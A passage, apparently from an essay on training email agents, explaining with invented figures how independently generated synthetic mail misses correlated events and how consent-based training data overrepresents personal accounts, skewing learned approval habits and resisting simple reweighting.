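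Developers can use totals like these to write synthetic mail. They might find that suppliers correct 10% of invoices and buyers amend 10% of orders, then generate mailboxes with the same rates. If the software treats the two as unrelated, both will occur in only 1% of purchases. In real offices they may usually happen together, because amended orders often cause wrong invoices, and the true figure could be close to 10%. Cases like the lamp invoice, which involves both, would then be far too rare in training. A language model trained on real mail would pick up such connections without anyone measuring them, but it might also copy real names and sentences into the synthetic messages.

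### Learning from the people who agree

Each of these methods still needs somebody's permission, and people who give it differ from people who refuse. The default exclusion of business accounts alone removes much of the mail that an office agent is meant to handle. With invented numbers, an agent's users might divide like this:

| | Share of all users | Want to approve each email | Permit training |
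|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Business accounts | 50% | 80% | 2% |

Of all users, 55% want to approve each email before the agent sends it. Among users who permit training, only 32% do, because nearly everyone in that group has a personal account. A model trained on their reactions would learn to send mail without asking, including in the offices where a misdirected email can do the most damage. Collecting more data under the same terms would only make the developer more confident in the 32% figure, which is too low for users as a whole.

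The developer could correct for this by counting each business user's reactions 20 times, since business users are 20 times less likely to permit training. That gives the right answer if the 2% who permit it resemble other business users. But people who agree to share company mail are probably less cautious than their colleagues. If only half of those who agree want to approve each email, the corrected figure is 40%, still well below 55%.

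A developer can find some of these errors without collecting anyone's mail. It can ask a random sample of business customers whether they want to approve each email, and the manager can answer without sharing anything her supplier wrote.
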